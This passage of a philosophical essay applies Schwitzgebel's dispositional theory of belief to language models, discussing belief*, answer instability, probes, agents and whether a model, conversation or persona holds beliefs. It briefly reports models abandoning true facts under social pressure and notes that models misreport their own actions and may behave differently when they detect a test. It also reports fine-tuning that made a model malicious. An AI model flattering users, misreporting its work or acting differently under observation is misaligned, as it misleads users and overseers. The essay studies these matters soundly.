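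Schwitzgebel makes the same point with Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely defends him to her husband, but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. We could say that she believes different things on the two occasions, but that leaves open what she believes at work, while she is absorbed in a client's account. Forgetting a name also happens over time, but in any one week of the middle decades, the person's dispositions are already mixed.

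Finally, a person may have several definite beliefs that he keeps apart. David Lewis once thought that a street in Princeton and a nearby railway were roughly parallel, although he took one to run north–south and the other east–west. He would presumably have given the same answer about the street wherever he was asked, but he had never put his beliefs together. By contrast, the man who is forgetting Konstantin's surname has no second belief that it was something else. Antonio is harder to distinguish from Lewis, because his mind might contain one store of beliefs that he uses in church and another that he uses in debates. These stores would explain his mixed dispositions, but the dispositions would still be mixed. The dispute with representationalists is partly about whether he would then have two contradictory beliefs or be in between.

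### Whether a changeable credence would do

Rowbottom doubts that we need a new category. He writes D(*p*, *B*) for a person's degree of belief in a proposition *p* given background information *B*. The same person can consistently have D(*p*, *B*) = 0 and D(*p*, *B*₁) = 1. For example, you can be certain that the shop is open given that today is Monday, and certain that it is shut given that today is Sunday, without changing your mind about its hours. Antonio's confidence could differ between church and debate in the same way, if his information differs.

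This fits the shop better than it fits Antonio, who doesn't seem to learn anything relevant by walking into a church. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ellen, makes the difficulty clearer. She studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she would withdraw the generalisation if that word came to mind. She has the same information throughout, but she doesn't always think of it.

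Rowbottom considers a similar possibility. If Antonio would bet differently on God's existence purely because of his mood, then degrees of belief can be very unstable, and in-between believing might just be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. This description seems reasonable, but anyone who accepts it grants much of the dispositionalist's view. We can no longer predict from Antonio's credence at one moment what he would bet an hour later in different surroundings. To describe him, we would need a dispositional profile that lists his credence in each setting.

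Rowbottom's point about feelings is stronger. He cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that people often feel almost nothing about the things they believe most firmly, because they take them for granted. A feeling of certainty during a church service may therefore be poor evidence of high credence. If Antonio would accept the same bet at the same odds in the church and in the debating hall, his credence is steady and only his feelings vary. Schwitzgebel counts feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief, so he would still find a mismatch, but a smaller one.

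### Whether a representation can be half stored

Schwitzgebel thinks that such cases favour dispositionalism, because representations seem to be discrete. Representationalists often use the metaphor of a "belief box": a person believes something when a sentence with that content is in the box. A sentence is either in the box or not, so a representationalist seems to have to say that at some moment Konstantin's surname goes from present but hard to reach to absent. Schwitzgebel finds this odd. On his theory there is no such moment, because the dispositions weaken or disappear at different times.

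Rowbottom objects that even when Schwitzgebel lived across the hall, he couldn't have remembered the name while blind drunk. If remembering only in some conditions makes a belief in-between, then every belief is in-between. Schwitzgebel's treatment of excuses provides an answer. Drunkenness excuses the failure, as a blackout would, because it affects a narrow range of circumstances and wears off. The man who can't produce the name at fifty has no such excuse, since he is sober, wants to remember, and will fail again tomorrow.

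The representationalists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the argument rests on a misreading of the belief-box metaphor. The belief box was meant to explain how a person can believe, doubt or hope for the same thing by having different relations to one representation, and was not a theory of memory. A mind may have several stores, hold a claim in one and its denial in another, and use different stores on different occasions. A representation can also be fully present but hard to retrieve. Its accessibility can vary with how many mental processes can use it, how quickly, and in how many conditions. The gradual forgetting could then be a gradual loss of access to a representation that is still there. They add that the story leaves out the information needed to decide this, and that tests of recall and recognition could help to supply it.

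Moore and Botterill agree, and argue that Schwitzgebel's cases are of different kinds. They regard the forgotten name as a problem of access. They think Antonio has two contradictory beliefs. One is a belief in a higher power, sustained by strong feelings that religious settings arouse. In a debate he can't support it with reasons, and opposing arguments sway him. Cases in which habits or automatic reactions conflict with a conscious belief may form a third group. They object that a dispositionalist describes all these people the same way, as partly matching a stereotype, and so neglects important differences.

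They also deny that every belief is stored as a sentence. People know what coffee smells like and what a friend's face looks like, although they could hardly put either into words. A London taxi driver's knowledge of the streets seems more like a map. These formats may degrade at different rates. A map can fade in one corner, and a remembered face can lose detail, so the idea of a partly stored representation is less strange than it sounds. Rowbottom notes that an impressionist painting of the Houses of Parliament represents them less accurately than a scale model does. Names can also be partly remembered, as when someone recalls only that a name was short and began with O.

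Schwitzgebel (2022) answered the proposal about contradictory beliefs in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, before Moore and Botterill's paper appeared. He argues that it doesn't help to say that someone like Antonio believes both that God exists and that God doesn't exist, unless we add that he acts and reacts like a theist in some respects and like an atheist in others. Once we add that, we have described his dispositions, and the claim that he has two beliefs adds nothing. On a dispositional theory, Antonio couldn't fully have both beliefs, any more than a person could fully match the profiles of an introvert and an extravert at once. If psychologists found good evidence that Antonio has contradictory representations, Schwitzgebel would accept that he has them, but he denies that a representation is a belief.

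This reply assumes the dispositional theory, so it won't persuade a representationalist. It also understates what the two stores would add, which is an explanation of why Antonio's dispositions divide as they do. But Moore and Botterill come closer to Schwitzgebel when they say that having a representation of something doesn't settle what a person really believes. For them, a belief is a representation with the right sort of influence on what a person does, thinks and feels. Influence comes in degrees, so their theory allows in-between cases for much the same reason as his does. For example, a representation that affects only what someone picks from a list once in twenty years has some of the right influence but lacks most of it.

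I think this considerably weakens the argument from in-between cases to dispositionalism. The cases count against any theory on which storing a representation is enough for full belief, because such a theory implies that the man who needs a list and a vivid reminder believes the name was Orlov as fully as he did at eighteen. A theory that requires both a representation and its influence avoids this objection. The remaining disagreement is about whether belief requires a representation at all, and mixed dispositions don't settle that.

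### Whether there is a stereotype to match

Moore and Botterill's other, more fundamental argument is that most beliefs have no stereotype. If they are right, nobody can partially match the stereotype for such a belief, and Schwitzgebel's definition of in-between believing fails. Their starting point, which is close to Chisholm's, is that what a person does depends on all her beliefs, desires and other attitudes together. For example, Socrates drank from a cup he knew contained hemlock, though most people with that belief would leave the cup alone.

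Moore and Botterill think that dispositionalists choose unusually convenient examples. The belief that it is raining goes with carrying an umbrella because most people want to stay dry. But someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, and a list of the possible reactions would soon become unmanageable. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has little bearing on what most people want. Its stereotype seems to be only that believers will say so if they want to be informative, and an account based on that would be a quiz-game theory of belief. Moore and Botterill compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long various journeys between them take, and treating limping as an exception.

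The 6.30 example is the less serious of the two. Schwitzgebel allows the dispositions to mention desires, and his theory never promised a complete list of them, so it doesn't matter that the list is endless. The Napoleon example does show that many stereotypes are thin, but a person can still partly match a thin stereotype. In the case of Konstantin's surname, nearly all the relevant dispositions concern producing, recognising or correcting a name, yet they are lost at different times. There is less evidence with a thin stereotype, so one failure matters more.

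Rowbottom identifies a related problem with Schwitzgebel's claim that, roughly, the more of the stereotypical dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes. The list of these dispositions is endless, so it is hard to know what a proportion of it would be. Rowbottom also describes a prankster who is sure that the ice is thin. He shudders, skates warily, draws conclusions and imagines disasters, but he doesn't warn anyone or contradict people who say it is safe, because he would enjoy seeing someone fall in. He has five of the nine dispositions in Ryle's description of the skater, so simple counting would put him about halfway, although he has no doubt that the ice is thin.

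Schwitzgebel can answer that the prankster's silence is excused, like the silence of the man who hides his beer from a guest. We have to set aside excused failures before asking how well someone matches the pattern. This answer works, but it means we can't measure how far in between someone is. Nobody can say that Antonio is 40 per cent of the way to believing in God, and two careful observers may disagree about borderline cases.

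### What "in between" leaves unexplained

When we call a case of belief in-between, we reject the demand for a yes or no, but the label by itself explains very little. If the discussion stopped there, Moore and Botterill's complaint would be fair. In his 2015 post *How in between cases of belief differ*, Schwitzgebel writes that two concerns about his account have nagged him since the beginning. One is how belief can cause behaviour, and the other is how in-between cases differ from one another.

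In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel says that a careful description has to state in which respects the person matches the stereotype and in which she doesn't. It should also look for a familiar pattern in the mismatches and say which dispositions matter most for the purpose at hand. He lists such patterns, which are more informative than the general term "in-between believing". In partial forgetting, the person is less likely to succeed with fewer prompts, so we can predict that someone who can produce a surname unaided will also recognise it on a list, but someone who recognises it may not be able to produce it. Ellen's pattern is unreflective inconsistency. She would probably drop her generalisation if she thought about it for a minute, whereas thinking harder may not help a man who has nearly forgotten a name.

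Ignorance of a related fact produces a different pattern. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Pierre doesn't know that "London" and "Londres" are names for the same city. He sincerely asserts in English that London is ugly, and denies it in French. His answer depends on the wording because he lacks that one piece of information.

These patterns still describe what happens without explaining its cause, which is a question for psychology. Geraldine, for example, deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, while denying that her own son does. Schwitzgebel mentions this as a recognisable detail. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it with the theory of cognitive dissonance: the conversation activates two conflicting beliefs about her son, and she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Their account may be wrong, but we would want some explanation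 of this kind, and describing Geraldine as "in between" doesn't give one.

The notion of in-between believing is more useful as a warning about method. Developmental psychologists disagree about the age at which children know such things as that objects still exist when nobody can see them. Schwitzgebel observes that those who favour an early age tend to dismiss the harder tests as too demanding, while those who favour a late age tend to dismiss the easier ones. If children acquire the relevant dispositions unevenly over months or years, equally good tests should give different ages, and there may be no single right age.

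His claim that no further question remains about what the person *really* believes applies only once someone has described all the dispositions. An observer who says "in between" after a few questions may not have asked enough. The same goes for the invented model that gave 27 and then 28 for cobalt. One could also test whether it can choose 27 from a list when it fails to produce the number unaided. If it could, its failures would resemble a familiar human pattern, though the cause might be quite different.

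## Which dispositions count when behaviour is mostly text

If an experimenter rewords the cobalt question or gives the model a list of numbers to choose from, the model only produces more text. Ryle's skater, who believes the ice is thin, shudders and keeps to the edge of the pond, and both reactions belong to the stereotype for that belief. A chatbot has no body, so it can do neither. Schwitzgebel defines a narrower notion for machines, belief*, and considers how well they fit it, rather than concluding that they can't believe anything or that text is enough for belief.

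### Belief* and its five conditions

Schwitzgebel introduced the term in a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), and developed it in his later paper on superficialism. A system has a belief* if it has a believer's behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that one could ultimately describe in terms of behaviour. Whether it has any experiences makes no difference. In the paper he gives five conditions for a language model to believe* a proposition P, such as that Paris is the capital of France:

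- It consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly.
- It frequently outputs P, or text consistent with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely outputs the negation of P, or anything that would read as an admission of ignorance if a person had written it. It also rarely denies what obviously follows from P, given its other beliefs*.
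- When P and its other beliefs* obviously imply a further proposition that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs that proposition or enters a state that makes it easier to output later.
- It keeps these dispositions fairly stably unless it receives new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel does not define "consistently" or "rarely" numerically, and he considers this vagueness an advantage, since "extravert" is vague in the same way. A belief ascription only has to be good enough for its purpose.

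The 2023 post listed only the first four conditions, although it criticised models for lacking stable opinions. It also penalised models for denying propositions that *imply* P, which is too strict. A model is right to deny that Paris is the capital of both France and Spain, even though that claim implies that Paris is the capital of France. The paper's version instead concerns propositions that follow from P. A model that believes* that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris is on the Seine should rarely deny that the French capital is on the Seine.

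Readiness to revise an answer in response to new evidence matters as much as stability in giving it. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that someone believes something only if she can give it up in the face of strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider whether this rules out language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. They reply that a model does adjust to evidence within a conversation, so it could have occurrent beliefs even if it has no dispositional ones. A dispositionalist needn't give up dispositional beliefs here, because fixed weights can support a disposition to say "Paris" until someone produces good evidence that France's capital has moved.

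### Paris and manganese

In 2023 Schwitzgebel suggested to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that Nice was the capital of France, and it contradicted him. It also used the correct fact to suggest destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that maybe GPT-4 believed* that Paris is the capital. Its answers were less consistent when he asked which element is two places to the right of manganese. GPT-4 answered iron, then switched without explanation to technetium, which is element 43 and sits directly below manganese.

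Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply of March 2025, which called element 27 iron and then cobalt, is a stranger failure, because the model wrote down everything it needed. Schwitzgebel reports that it sometimes got the question right on other attempts. Still, this reply counts against the model on the condition about denials, because "iron" is incompatible with "cobalt", and on the condition about inference. The failed inference is also evidence against belief* in the premises, since part of believing* that cobalt is number 27 is commonly drawing the obvious conclusions from it. But one lapse is compatible with "commonly", so a single reply can't show whether the model lacked a belief* about cobalt's number or only failed to use it correctly this time.

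In March 2025, as in 2023, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not meet his conditions "as a general matter". They invented things and changed their answers, and a user could coax them into making a statement and then retracting it. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes wouldn't choose. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, on which he found models very stable.

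Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the manganese question on newer models. There is evidence that the most capable of them are more consistent in general. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that a single inferred degree of belief predicts well how the most capable models respond to sixteen different prompts about the same case, and predicts the responses of weaker models much less well.

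In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ran the closest later test of the stability condition, using five facts as plain as the Paris one, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, but never offered evidence against the facts. In some conversations they got the model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then insisted that the capital was Barcelona. Models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted this. In other conversations they argued that the model couldn't check its scientific sources, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o eventually said that the Earth is flat. Some newer models resisted pressure that had worked on older ones, but models gave up each of the five facts in at least one conversation.

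These results show that a determined user can get a false answer from a model, but not how often ordinary users would. Sokol and colleagues also counted a model as giving in if it openly suspended judgement. A person might do the same after an hour with a clever sceptic and still believe that the Earth is round. Since Schwitzgebel requires only relative stability, a model could fail this test and still believe* that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

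### Assertion and inference

Four of the five conditions concern assertion and inference, and the fifth requires those dispositions to last. A text-only model can in principle meet all five.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs on the grounds that they can answer questions and make suggestions. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, similarly define a model's traits using only its responses to prompts, but do so mathematically. They define a trait by a function that takes a set of prompts and responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of questions that the model answered truthfully. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that its scores on repeated samples stay close to one value, as measured by the mean squared deviation.

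For belief, Ward and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel's condition about direct answers, but they also test inference. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They counted yes to all three as coherent, counted yes to the first two and no to the third as incoherent, and set aside other combinations. Larger models did somewhat better, but Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 broke the trend with the best score. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score, so the score means little unless the model can also say no.

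A model can also score consistently without having settled answers. Suppose a model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin. In repeated samples it will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. With 10,000 questions it will usually score between 49 and 51 per cent, which is a very consistent trait on this definition, although the model has no steady answer to any question. To find out whether it believes* a particular proposition, an experimenter has to test the model on that proposition many times and in many ways.

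Ward and colleagues also examined what happens within a conversation. They call a trait stationary if its scores have the same distribution from one stretch of the conversation to the next, and reflective if the model's expected score in each stretch equals its score in the stretch before. When they filled the start of a conversation with many false answers, GPT-4 began to imitate them by answering falsely, but the older models they tested did not. They suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. False answers to earlier questions are no evidence about the next one, so by Schwitzgebel's standard this is instability, and GPT-4's greater capability may have caused it.

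### Whether to look inside instead

Inference is a further problem because people draw many conclusions silently. In the 2023 post, Schwitzgebel worried that checking a model's cognitive dispositions might mean examining its internals, which a superficialist would rather avoid. He proposed judging the dispositions indirectly from behaviour, as people did with one another before there was a science of psychology.

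Many researchers prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. They usually use a probe, a small separate program that takes the model's internal activity as input. They give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", label each one true or false, and train the probe to recover the labels from the activity alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the model presumably represents something like truth. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use probes to investigate belief-like representations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting such a representation as a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and guide the model's output.

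Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. Acceptance, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, means treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, and drop the assumption outside work. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. Probes trained on labelled sentences aren't designed to detect these differences. They may not even track truth, since the property "widely believed by experts" would fit nearly all the same labels.

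The objection is stronger against the usual practice than against Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, one of which already requires a representation to guide the model's output. An experimenter could also run a probe while varying the stakes, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a place. But a dispositionalist has a further reason to begin with behaviour. On that view, a probe at best detects the condition underlying a belief, and nobody can identify that condition without knowing how the model is disposed to answer and act.

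Behaviour also has weaknesses as evidence. Friedman and Duede note that models often give misleading accounts of what they have done, and that a system might behave differently if it detected a test.

### Tools and bodies

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models represent the world, but they consider it an open question whether the models have robust dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief also requires representations to combine with desires to produce action. A chatbot seems to have few actions available, because all it does is write.

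Goldstein and Levinstein answer that writing is a way of acting. Much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason why a person whose whole life was confined to text should lack beliefs. They cite a study in which versions of ChatGPT played bargaining games, including the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. After ChatGPT-3 had played the responder, it tended to make higher offers as proposer. They take such behaviour to suggest that models can reason strategically about other players. But one would expect the same behaviour from a system that is easily swayed by the text it has just seen, so the example is weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

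Agents that can use tools provide better evidence about belief than text-only models do. Suppose a coding agent reports that a bug is in a certain file, then opens that file and repairs it. It has shown a disposition to act on the claim as well as to assert it. A text-only model can only describe where it would look. Friedman and Duede count tool calls as behaviour for this reason. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then offered them a choice of disposable or reusable utensils through a tool. Measuring both statements and choices is important because they can conflict.

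Goldstein and Levinstein think three features of agents weaken the case for attributing beliefs and desires to them. An agent gets its goals from the user, it starts each session afresh, and its training may have produced only shallow tendencies that change with the prompt. The first feature seems the least troubling, since a locksmith gets his goals from his customers and still has beliefs about locks. Knowing an agent's goal also makes it easier to work out its beliefs from its actions.

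Some behaviourists might say that belief requires bodily action in the world we share. On that view, as Schwitzgebel points out, a robot might believe things but a text-only model never could. His example is a nurse's assistant robot fetching a patient's pills. People will say that it knows where the pills are if it rolls straight to the right drawer, and that it doesn't if it has to search the room.

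Now suppose someone secretly moves the pills. Psychologists use a similar test with young children, who have to predict where a person will look for something that was moved while she was away. The robot goes to the old drawer, and people will explain this by saying it thinks the pills are still there. If it is sophisticated enough, it will also tell others that they are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it will ask whether somebody has moved them, and it will search or call for help. At the very least, it won't go through the motions of giving the patient pills it doesn't have. Each of these responses makes sense if the robot believed* the pills were in the drawer, and would be hard to predict otherwise.

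Lacking a body may excuse a text-only model from acting on a belief, as paralysis excuses a person. But the cases differ, because the model has nothing like a paralysed person's thwarted intention to open the drawer. Connecting the model to a robot arm would show what it does when it can act. Google did this with PaLM-E, which picked out a bag of potato chips from other objects when a user asked for it. Someone who insists on bodily action can still reply that the model and arm together are a new system, whose dispositions are not evidence of the dispositions the model had before.

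### Feeling

Tools and robot bodies don't supply conscious experience, the remaining part of Schwitzgebel's stereotype. Unlike behaviourists and interpretationists, Schwitzgebel requires it. So if the nurse's robot has no experiences, then like the zombie, it could be a perfect example of a believer* and still be only a borderline believer.

In 2023 he presumed that language models had no phenomenal dispositions. He is more guarded in the later paper, where he says that most scientists and most of the public think AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. But he expects this agreement to break down and not return for a long time, because every test of consciousness will rest on assumptions that somebody can reasonably reject.

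People can use "belief*" to describe machines for now, but Schwitzgebel expects them to drop the asterisk, which is hard to pronounce, until the meaning of "believe" changes. Chris Jenson, a reader of the 2023 post, objected in the comments that this would mislead people. If "belief" and "belief*" sound the same, he argued, some listeners will take the ordinary word literally and treat language models as conscious too soon, including in discussions of public policy. Schwitzgebel didn't address this in his reply to the comments. In his paper, he says that people will need other words for the difference that consciousness makes, but he doesn't suggest any.

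### A missing part or an unsteady one

A language model can therefore be an in-between believer because it lacks a whole part of the stereotype or because it is unsteady in the parts it has, and these two reasons are largely independent. If GPT-4 has no feelings, this places its beliefs about Paris and manganese in between to the same extent. Unsteadiness, however, varies from one proposition to the next. GPT-4 was steady about Paris but not about manganese, and further training might make it steady about both without giving it any experiences.

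The difference also affects what an observer can predict. Someone who knows that a model reliably treats Paris as the capital of France, in both its answers and its inferences, can predict what it will write about French geography whether or not it feels anything. If she knows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unsteady about manganese, she can expect mixed answers and will need to check each one. Human cases such as Antonio's nearly always involve unsteadiness, because people can ordinarily speak, act and feel, but they use these capacities unevenly. Belief* leaves feeling out by definition, so only unsteadiness, or a failure to infer or act, can make a system an in-between believer*.

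Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies without committing to either. One is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it says what serves that goal rather than what it believes. This could explain why a model told its "friend" that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. It doesn't explain the manganese case, where the user wanted the right answer, so the wrong answer "iron" didn't please them.

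The other reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so different answers in different conversations are no more contradictory than different answers from two people. That may account for some of the variation that Schwitzgebel complained about, but it doesn't explain why Claude called element 27 iron and then cobalt within a single reply.

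## Whose dispositions: the model, the conversation or the character

Suppose two people who have both had a stomach ulcer ask the same chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and both give it the same information. It recommends the drug to one and correctly warns the other not to take it, because ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed. If the trained model has the beliefs, it has contradicted itself. If each conversation is a separate believer, two believers disagree, as two doctors might, and neither is inconsistent.

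We can't call a chatbot's answers incoherent until we decide whose answers they are. The *bearer* of a disposition is the thing that has it. With people, the bearer is seldom in doubt. Antonio is sure about God in church and unsure in debates, but he is the same man with the same memory in both places. Two conversations with a chatbot usually share the model's weights but no memory. The main candidates for the bearer are the trained model, the single conversation and the character the model plays. *The Artificial Self* treats all three as coherent ways of drawing the boundary of an AI.

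### The trained model

If the model is what has the belief, the relevant dispositions are its tendencies to answer in every context it could be given. An experimenter would estimate them by asking about ibuprofen in many fresh conversations, with different wordings. If the model warned ulcer patients against the drug in 97 conversations out of 100, a conversation in which it recommended the drug would look like a lapse. If it warned them only about half the time, it would at best be in between believing and not believing that ibuprofen is dangerous for them.

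The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his three reasons. A model is an abstract object, a mathematical function that could exist even if no computer ever ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to seems to. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

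A dispositionalist can answer the first two reasons. A glass is fragile though its design isn't, so the bearer would have to be the model as it runs on actual computers. A bearer can also respond differently to different things without changing. The third reason is more serious, but how much it matters depends on the proposition. GPT-4 contradicted itself about manganese but answered consistently about Paris, so a model that lacks a coherent personality might still have a stable belief* that Paris is the capital of France.

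### The conversation

Chalmers concludes that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". To avoid the dispute over whether they really believe anything, he speaks of *quasi-beliefs*. A system quasi-believes a proposition if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. The term serves much the same purpose as belief*, though Chalmers draws on interpretationism and Schwitzgebel on dispositionalism. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape.

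Chalmers concludes that when we chat with a language model, we are talking to a *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before. He rules out the physical machine because a company may process one message of a chat in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine handles many other people's chats. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which is one cart that a customer can fill and empty, even though computers around the world maintain it. He also rules out a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the work. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example when a question needs a slower model that reasons at length, and the user may notice no break.

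He compares threads with the characters in the television series *Severance*, whose work and home selves share a body but no memories. He has some sympathy for the view that psychological continuity, rather than the body, makes someone the same person over time.

Beckmann and Butlin agree that the conversation is a strong candidate, but they think a change of model puts a new mind in it. As a network processes each token, it stores intermediate results and uses them at later steps. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its line began with "His hunger" and ended with "rabbit", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active inside the network before it had written the first word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and it might finish with "habit". When the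 same model moves to another machine, it recomputes nearly the same internal states from the text, so Beckmann and Butlin don't think such a move counts against treating the conversation as one mind.

This matters in the ibuprofen case because two models can respond differently to the same transcript. If the service switched models after the recommendation, the thread might start warning the patient without being given any evidence. Schwitzgebel's stability condition counts against calling the earlier tendency a belief* of the thread, but not against calling it a belief* of the first virtual instance, which kept the tendency for as long as it existed.

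An experimenter can find out what a conversation is disposed to do by saving it and continuing it in many different ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* did something similar with unfinished reasoning. In one copy of the chat that recommended ibuprofen, she might ask which painkiller to buy for an aunt with an ulcer, and in another, whether ibuprofen irritates the stomach. If the copies keep treating the drug as harmless, that conversation has much of the profile of someone who believes it is harmless. The other conversation lacks that profile, without contradicting the first.

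The main difficulty is that a conversation may acquire its belief by stating it. Suppose the model, asked about a drug, was about equally likely to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No", and the software happened to draw "Yes". That word then made further reassurance more likely. People do this too. Festinger and Carlsmith's participants seem to have come to like a task after praising it for a dollar. But we usually suppose that a doctor recommends a drug because she already thinks it safe. If the conversation had no settled tendency before the reply began, the recommendation didn't express a belief of the conversation, even if it produced one.

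Treating every conversation as a separate believer can also hide what conversations have in common. A hospital that tests a chatbot in 100 chats learns a good deal about what it will do in the next one, because the same weights produce them all.

Congdon objects that threads have no clear boundary. Two different models could in principle write alternate tokens, and he expects the result would still be coherent. He proposes that if threads exist at all, they exist token by token. That seems too fine a division for a theory of belief. A single step produces one token and then ends, so it can't draw a conclusion from what it wrote or stand by it under questioning.

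### The character

Congdon also points out that telling a model to play a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs. He takes this as a reason to talk of prediction instead of belief, since the model is only predicting what such a character would say. One could equally conclude that the beliefs belong to the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a realist view of such characters, in which they arise within a conversation and are sustained by the user and one or more models together. On that view, treating characters as if they had beliefs that continue through the conversation can be useful, whether or not they are conscious.

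Beckmann and Butlin define a *persona* more narrowly, as a stable dispositional profile that one can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A model can play Charles Darwin on request, but they regard this as a shallow role on top of a persona, usually that of the helpful assistant. An assistant playing Voldemort, for example, still refuses harmful requests. A study that used probes on models in historical roles supports the distinction, though it bears mainly on how prompts affect belief.

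Their evidence for personas comes from inside the networks. After researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes, it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Other groups traced such changes to a *persona vector*, a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Pushing the activity along that direction made a model malicious, and pushing it the opposite way restored its usual behaviour. Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions as 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and compared the activity. Four dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation in one model, but it took 19 in another. In all three, characters differed most in how far they were from the ordinary assistant.

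Beckmann and Butlin added a small test of their own with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using a single conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They moved only the stored activity from its earlier replies about 15 per cent towards the assistant, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". They describe the results as preliminary.

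They derive two views from this evidence. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of one conversation during which one persona is active, so a chat that drifts from the assistant persona to another contains two minds in succession. An opponent can point to Phineas Gage, a railway worker who remained the same person even though his personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. The opponent can also say that the later persona has access to everything the earlier one left in the conversation.

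On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces behaviour whenever a given persona is active. Everyone who talks to the assistant is therefore talking to the same mind. If a user loses her account and gets the model to produce the same character again, it is natural to say she has partly recovered it. But the two conversations share no memories, which Beckmann and Butlin count as the view's main disadvantage. They don't choose between the views, but conclude that both are serious rivals to the virtual instance.

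The model-persona view also allows one mind to hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event. They reply that what each branch of the mind has heard explains its belief, just as different experiences explain a person's beliefs at different times. This reply doesn't explain the difference in the ibuprofen case, because both patients gave the assistant the same information. If the assistant persona is the bearer, its dispositions about the drug are mixed, much as the model's were.

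Saying that a careful persona answered one patient and a careless persona answered the other would restore coherence, but it explains nothing without independent evidence of two personas. Personas are coherent by definition, so adding one can always remove a contradiction. Independent evidence might be that the careless persona also dismisses questions about maximum doses, or that internal activity falls into separate regions. Beckmann and Butlin think there is partial evidence for at least three such regions, but the model-persona view fails if there are no clear boundaries between characters. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that the ordinary notion of an AI surely doesn't include activation vectors or persona regions. That shouldn't trouble a superficialist, who would identify a character by its behavior and treat the regions as the underlying cause.

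Which bearer matters may depend on why someone is asking, as it did with the child and the Pilgrims. A hospital deciding whether to buy the chatbot needs to know about the model, while a patient deciding whether to rely on the next reply needs to know about her conversation. Neither should switch bearers partway through, for instance by treating two chats as one believer when they agree and as two when they don't.

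### Teaching a model about its own mistakes

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 research note, describes an experimental attempt to distinguish the model from its character. On one hypothesis, the network predicts what the character "Qwen3" would say, including its mistakes, so the network may have information that the character lacks. On the other, there is nothing behind the character, and it uses everything the network has learned.

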